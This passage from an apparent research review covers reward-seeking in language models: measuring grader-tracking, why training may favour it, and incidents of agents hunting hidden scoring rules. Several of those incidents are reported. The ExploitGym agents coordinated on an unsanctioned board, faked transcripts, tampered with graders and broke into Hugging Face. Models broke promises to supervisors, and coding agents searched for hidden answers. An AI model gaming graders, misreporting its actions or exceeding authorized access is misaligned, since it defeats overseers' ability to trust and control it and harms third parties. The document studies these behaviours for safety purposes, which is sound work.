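A stated rule may restrain only the behaviour it names. Zhong and colleagues banned editing tests, which was one of four cheating methods, and models used the other three. Ghosh's rule succeeded, but it named the only method Sonnet used, so the result is little evidence about rules that name the wrong thing. Hiding a check that carries useful information can also reduce honest performance, as happened when tests were hidden.

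Stated rules work on finished models because training taught those models to follow instructions, and further training can undo this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's unmonitored model, for instance, learned to cheat even though its prompt banned cheating. Ghosh cautions that the effect of a notice may not last under training pressure.

### Measuring what a model does with beliefs about its grader

A model may respond to a notice because it accepts the rule or because it expects to be caught, and Ghosh's data cannot separate these explanations. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the model concludes that nobody is checking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how much a model acts for the second reason, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call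 a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a reward-seeking model considers hardcoding the answers to some tests but refrains from hacking because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Conversely, a well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by learning to spin in circles, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward.

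Højmark and colleagues trained the model further on sets of about 4,600 invented news articles, style guides and internal memos that treat a preference as established fact. The documents describe only the preferences of the grader or another authority and never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognize such a statement as a test.

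One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is then:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority is needed because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial with a single authority, a model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

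To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please different authorities, one each for the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks. The average grader gap was 86 percentage points on a version that others had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

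They then applied the method to checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader over other authorities more often. Their choices changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the models had not just become more suggestible. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

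The researchers also tested a preference that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not complete the task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
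| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so reading about a grader that rewards completion did not make it dishonest. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promises, even though they also said the leaders wanted the task completed. A developer who saw only the 9% figure could mistake this promise-keeping for a commitment to honesty. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

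The main result comes from one training run, and checkpoints without safety training may behave differently from a released model. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out accidental differences between the documents that favour one authority. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The failed replication is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking, though one attempt on another model does not overturn the o3 result.

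Training o3 on scores produced a policy that made more use of whatever it had learned about the grader. Some o3 checkpoints also looked for grading scripts and read them. If the o3 result holds more widely, training on scores changes how much a policy uses information about the grader, so a description of the grader that would have little effect on an early checkpoint could strongly change the behaviour of a later one.

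### Why training might favour reward-seeking

No developer rewards a model for thinking about its grader, so the tendency must spread indirectly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this can happen with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. A training update multiplies the probability of each possible output by some factor, and these factors average 1. For a trait that is a fixed property of each output, the equation reduces to:

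change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with the factor

A trait becomes more common whenever the outputs that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait caused the gain. Suppose 10% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. Those answers succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%, and each update makes successful answers 10% more likely relative to failures. After one update, the share with the trait is 10.2%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 43% after 100 updates. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the traits sampled from language models during GRPO training.

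Training on more varied tasks may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which this happens even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start. The intuition is that training in any environment can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader wants, whereas a trick suited to one environment is reinforced only there.

Suppose that a strategy's odds double after every ten updates in which it succeeds, and that training lasts 200 updates. Tracking the grader works in every environment, but starts out 10,000 times rarer than each trick that works in only one. With a single environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick remains 10,000 times more common. With ten environments, each trick gets only 20 updates and doubles twice, while grader-tracking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 26 times as common as each trick. The example assumes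 that both strategies earn equal reward, and that honest problem-solving, which also works everywhere, is not competing with them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The o3 trend fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed one run and did not change how varied the training was.

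This prediction is a problem for developers, who usually respond to a learned shortcut by adding training examples on which the shortcut fails. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding examples may not work against reward-seeking. A policy that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward on the new examples too, so training can't distinguish it from a policy that shares the developers' aims.

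Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has violated a stated rule. If violations still increase reward on average, training can favour a policy that treats the rule as an obstacle over one that treats it as evidence of what the developers want. Alignment training may not correct this if the agent can distinguish it from task training, because the agent can then learn to respect rules only during alignment training. In Langlois and Everitt's gridworld, a policy likewise behaved well in the inspected simulation and exploited the flaw outside it.

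### Using knowledge of the grader on purpose

Some researchers accept that models will learn about their graders and propose ways to control the consequences. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that an exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer means defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still generalize badly. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests choosing in advance which motivation a flawed training process is most likely to produce. Developers would prepare the model so that any reward hacking strengthens a harmless set of reward-seeking traits rather than a more dangerous motive.

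*Evaluation-conditioned training* would put an accurate description of the grader into the training prompt. For example, half the coding tasks could state that only automatic tests count, and the other half that a person will also read the code. Each task would be graded as described, so the policy would learn to satisfy whichever evaluation the prompt described. Developers could then describe the more careful evaluation whenever they use the model, which would give a reward-seeking policy reason to write code that a careful reader would approve.

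This turns observation exposure into a control, but it works only while the policy treats the description as true. If nobody reads the code after release, a capable model may learn or infer that the description is false. The description can also reveal too much. Telling the model that a person will read the code sets a standard, but listing what that reader usually misses would help the model exploit those oversights. The method also trains the policy to follow its evaluator, which strengthens the dependence that Højmark and colleagues measured.

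### Rules with reasons

Developers can also train a model on rules together with the reasons for them. Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. The stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing.

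In principle, explaining a rule addresses the problem that Baum describes. A model that has learned only "do not edit the tests" can obey the rule and still write a special case to pass them. A model that has also learned that the tests exist to show whether the code works has reason to avoid both editing the tests and writing the special case. This is the intended effect, but it has not been measured. Ghosh's results for Claude 5.5 can't show it because they include no version of the same models trained without the constitution.

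Any such measurement would also have to distinguish a model that has adopted the reasons from one that has learned to produce what graders of the constitution reward. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a practical problem, citing preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues (2025) that the benefits of alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model had shown more awareness of its graders during training. Researchers could apply the contrastive method here by training one copy of a model on bare rules and another on the same rules with reasons, then comparing how much each copy changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

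## Incidents in which agents looked for hidden scoring rules

Højmark and colleagues gave their models beliefs about a grader. In ordinary training and evaluation, agents form such beliefs themselves, and some look for evidence about the grader. This is a problem for any check that developers hope to keep hidden, because a capable agent may try to find it.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

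In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. The instructions allowed it to use only the intended vulnerability, and any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

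OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

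Within hours of creating the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking in. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would read each transcript and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because the evidence was in its transcript.

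OpenAI had never implemented that check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader pointed out that the agents' mistake was reasonable, because ExploitGym's public code does penalize flags obtained by an unintended route.

Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to satisfy or defeat the scorer they imagined. They tried to substitute easier targets, alter their own transcripts and tamper with the grading. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, which could help only other agents. One of these attempts revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of the agent's actions, all apparently small tests.

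The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer.

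OpenAI's own account instead emphasizes the agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. The agents clearly wanted both solutions and information about the scorer. The scorer was arguably their main interest, because they could already produce their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to find.

The agents also identified the rule they were breaking. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even so, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer but seldom seemed concerned with deceiving people. One would expect this pattern from a reward-seeking policy.

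The agents could see the rule but not the mechanism that enforced it. The transcript check they imagined discouraged the simplest cheat, much as Ghosh's notices discouraged special cases. But it also gave them a reason to investigate the grader, and that investigation did far more harm than a false score would have. If the agents had been able to read OpenAI's actual grader, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped, leaving OpenAI with a misleading test result instead of a break-in.

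The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, could not run the main model, and relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Several LessWrong readers objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent.

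### Searches in hardened coding environments

The July agents had real openings to exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether coding models also search when there is nothing to find. The 20 tasks came from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Each required a change that the project's developers had since made, so later versions of the code contained the answer. Gui removed later changes from the stored project history, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the baseline.

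Gui then read the transcripts for attempts to find the answer instead of working it out. These included looking for later versions of the code, recovering deleted history, and searching the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests. Gui did not count ordinary browsing of the project history or recalling a fix from training.

Nearly every model searched through installed packages. One of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks involved build settings, so such a search was part of the job. Each model attempted each of the other nine tasks three times, and in 35 of the 72 model-task pairs, the model searched in at least one run. The two MiniMax models searched on eight of the nine tasks, and Kimi K2.7 searched on none. Gui did not consider anything Claude Opus 4.8 did on the 20 tasks to be cheating.

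In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a whole project and rewind it, so the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched the history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and wrote its own plan. The searches show that the models were inclined to look for the answer, but not that they could defeat the protections. The count is also broad, because Gui puts listing the system's installed libraries in the most severe category, although a programmer might do that for ordinary reasons.

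Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the searching. No model searched on the two tasks that involved correcting an email address and supplying a missing file-type label. However, Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between attempts. That variation is greatest for tasks a model sometimes solves, and it would be low for an impossible task as well as an easy one.

### Patches shaped by guesses about the grader

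A model can also act on a guess about the grader without searching for the grader itself. The Qwen Team measured this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at its training tasks. Hidden tests decided the reward. An automated reviewer read the record of each attempt and labelled the attempt *evaluator-aware patching* if the model kept or changed code because of how it expected the grader to behave, rather than because of what it had learned from debugging.

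The reviewer applied this label to 8.78% of attempts, which passed the tests 56.39% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Guessing may still have helped. If the model mostly guessed on tasks it would otherwise have passed half the time, a 56% pass rate would be an improvement.

In the same data, the model also looked through the project history in 21.11% of attempts. The researchers had already removed later changes from that history, and these attempts passed slightly less often than average. The model found and used an actual solution, such as a published copy of the fix, in only 4.32% of attempts, but 72.34% of those passed, so training on test results would tend to reinforce that behaviour. The 21.11% is not comparable with Gui's counts, because the Qwen Team's definition includes some ordinary uses of the project history.

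The team then trained a model with a monitor that penalized known shortcuts, and regularly added new ones to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests while using a flagged shortcut averaged 0.56%, compared with 28.57% for a model trained without the monitor. The share that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor was used to classify the attempts, so any that passed using a shortcut it didn't detect would be counted as clean. Measuring how much of the improvement was real would require a held-out monitor.

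### Cases from NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, provides independent evidence. In November 2025 it described cheating in its past evaluations of models from several developers. It used a language model to search the transcripts, and people confirmed every successful case. The search may have missed others, and the number of attempts per task varied between models.

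Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks:

- On 40 hacking challenges from Cybench, GPT-5 obtained answers from the internet three times and o3 once.
- On 498 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code twice, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the fault.
- On 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, which asks for attacks that use a particular vulnerability, several models produced the required effect on the target some other way. GPT-4o, for example, disabled a server by flooding it with data.

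Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited test files, but this did not affect their scores because the scoring system restored the originals before grading. That protection did not depend on secrecy, since the models could read and change the test files but not the copy used for grading.

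NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. That definition suits NIST's purpose of finding out whether a test measures the right ability, but it makes these cases weaker evidence of motive than the July transcripts. A model that downloads a newer version of a library may be trying to find the expected answer, or it may treat looking things up as normal programming.

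### Rival explanations for the searching

The cases show that leaving a check out of the prompt does not by itself keep agents from finding it. In July the agents learned about the grading from a public paper and extracted part of the scorer's command. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer in a configuration file left where they could access it.

These studies do not establish that hiding the criteria caused the agents to search for them, because none included a comparison group that could see the criteria. In controlled experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but those results do not settle the question either. The researchers counted a cheat only when a solution passed, so an agent that searched for the hidden tests and failed would not have been counted.

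Impossible tasks are a strong alternative to hidden criteria as an explanation for the July case. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The criteria were equally hidden for both groups of tasks, so concealment cannot explain the difference. It may still have contributed, because an agent with an impossible task and a visible grader would have had less to investigate.

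Other conditions also made the attack possible. The agents shared a software server that let them communicate and reach the internet. Some could work for days, and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Once the board existed, agents sent one another requests and encouragement, so the 700 attackers did not make 700 independent decisions.

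Earlier training is another explanation, and OpenAI provides direct evidence for it. The main research model had trained during a period when agents were already using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward. Reviews of past training showed that cheating and unauthorized probing both became more common as training progressed. Gui likewise attributes the searches by coding models to training environments that leaked answers, although that study did not compare models with different training. The contrast with Claude Opus 4.8, which faced the same hidden tests with the same tools, fits this explanation.

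A hidden test can reinforce searching for it when its result determines the reward. A policy that has already learned to search may also look for checks that never affect training, even though those checks don't reinforce searching.

Changing what the policy observes can also change its behaviour, even if the scorer stays hidden. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's coding product. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the software at the same time, so the tests do not show how much of the drop came from the instructions.

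Researchers could measure the effect of hiding scoring criteria by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks under three conditions: with no information about the grader, with an accurate description of it, and with its code visible but read-only. They would need to count failed searches for the criteria as well as successful cheats. Repeating the test on copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the searching was learned during that training.
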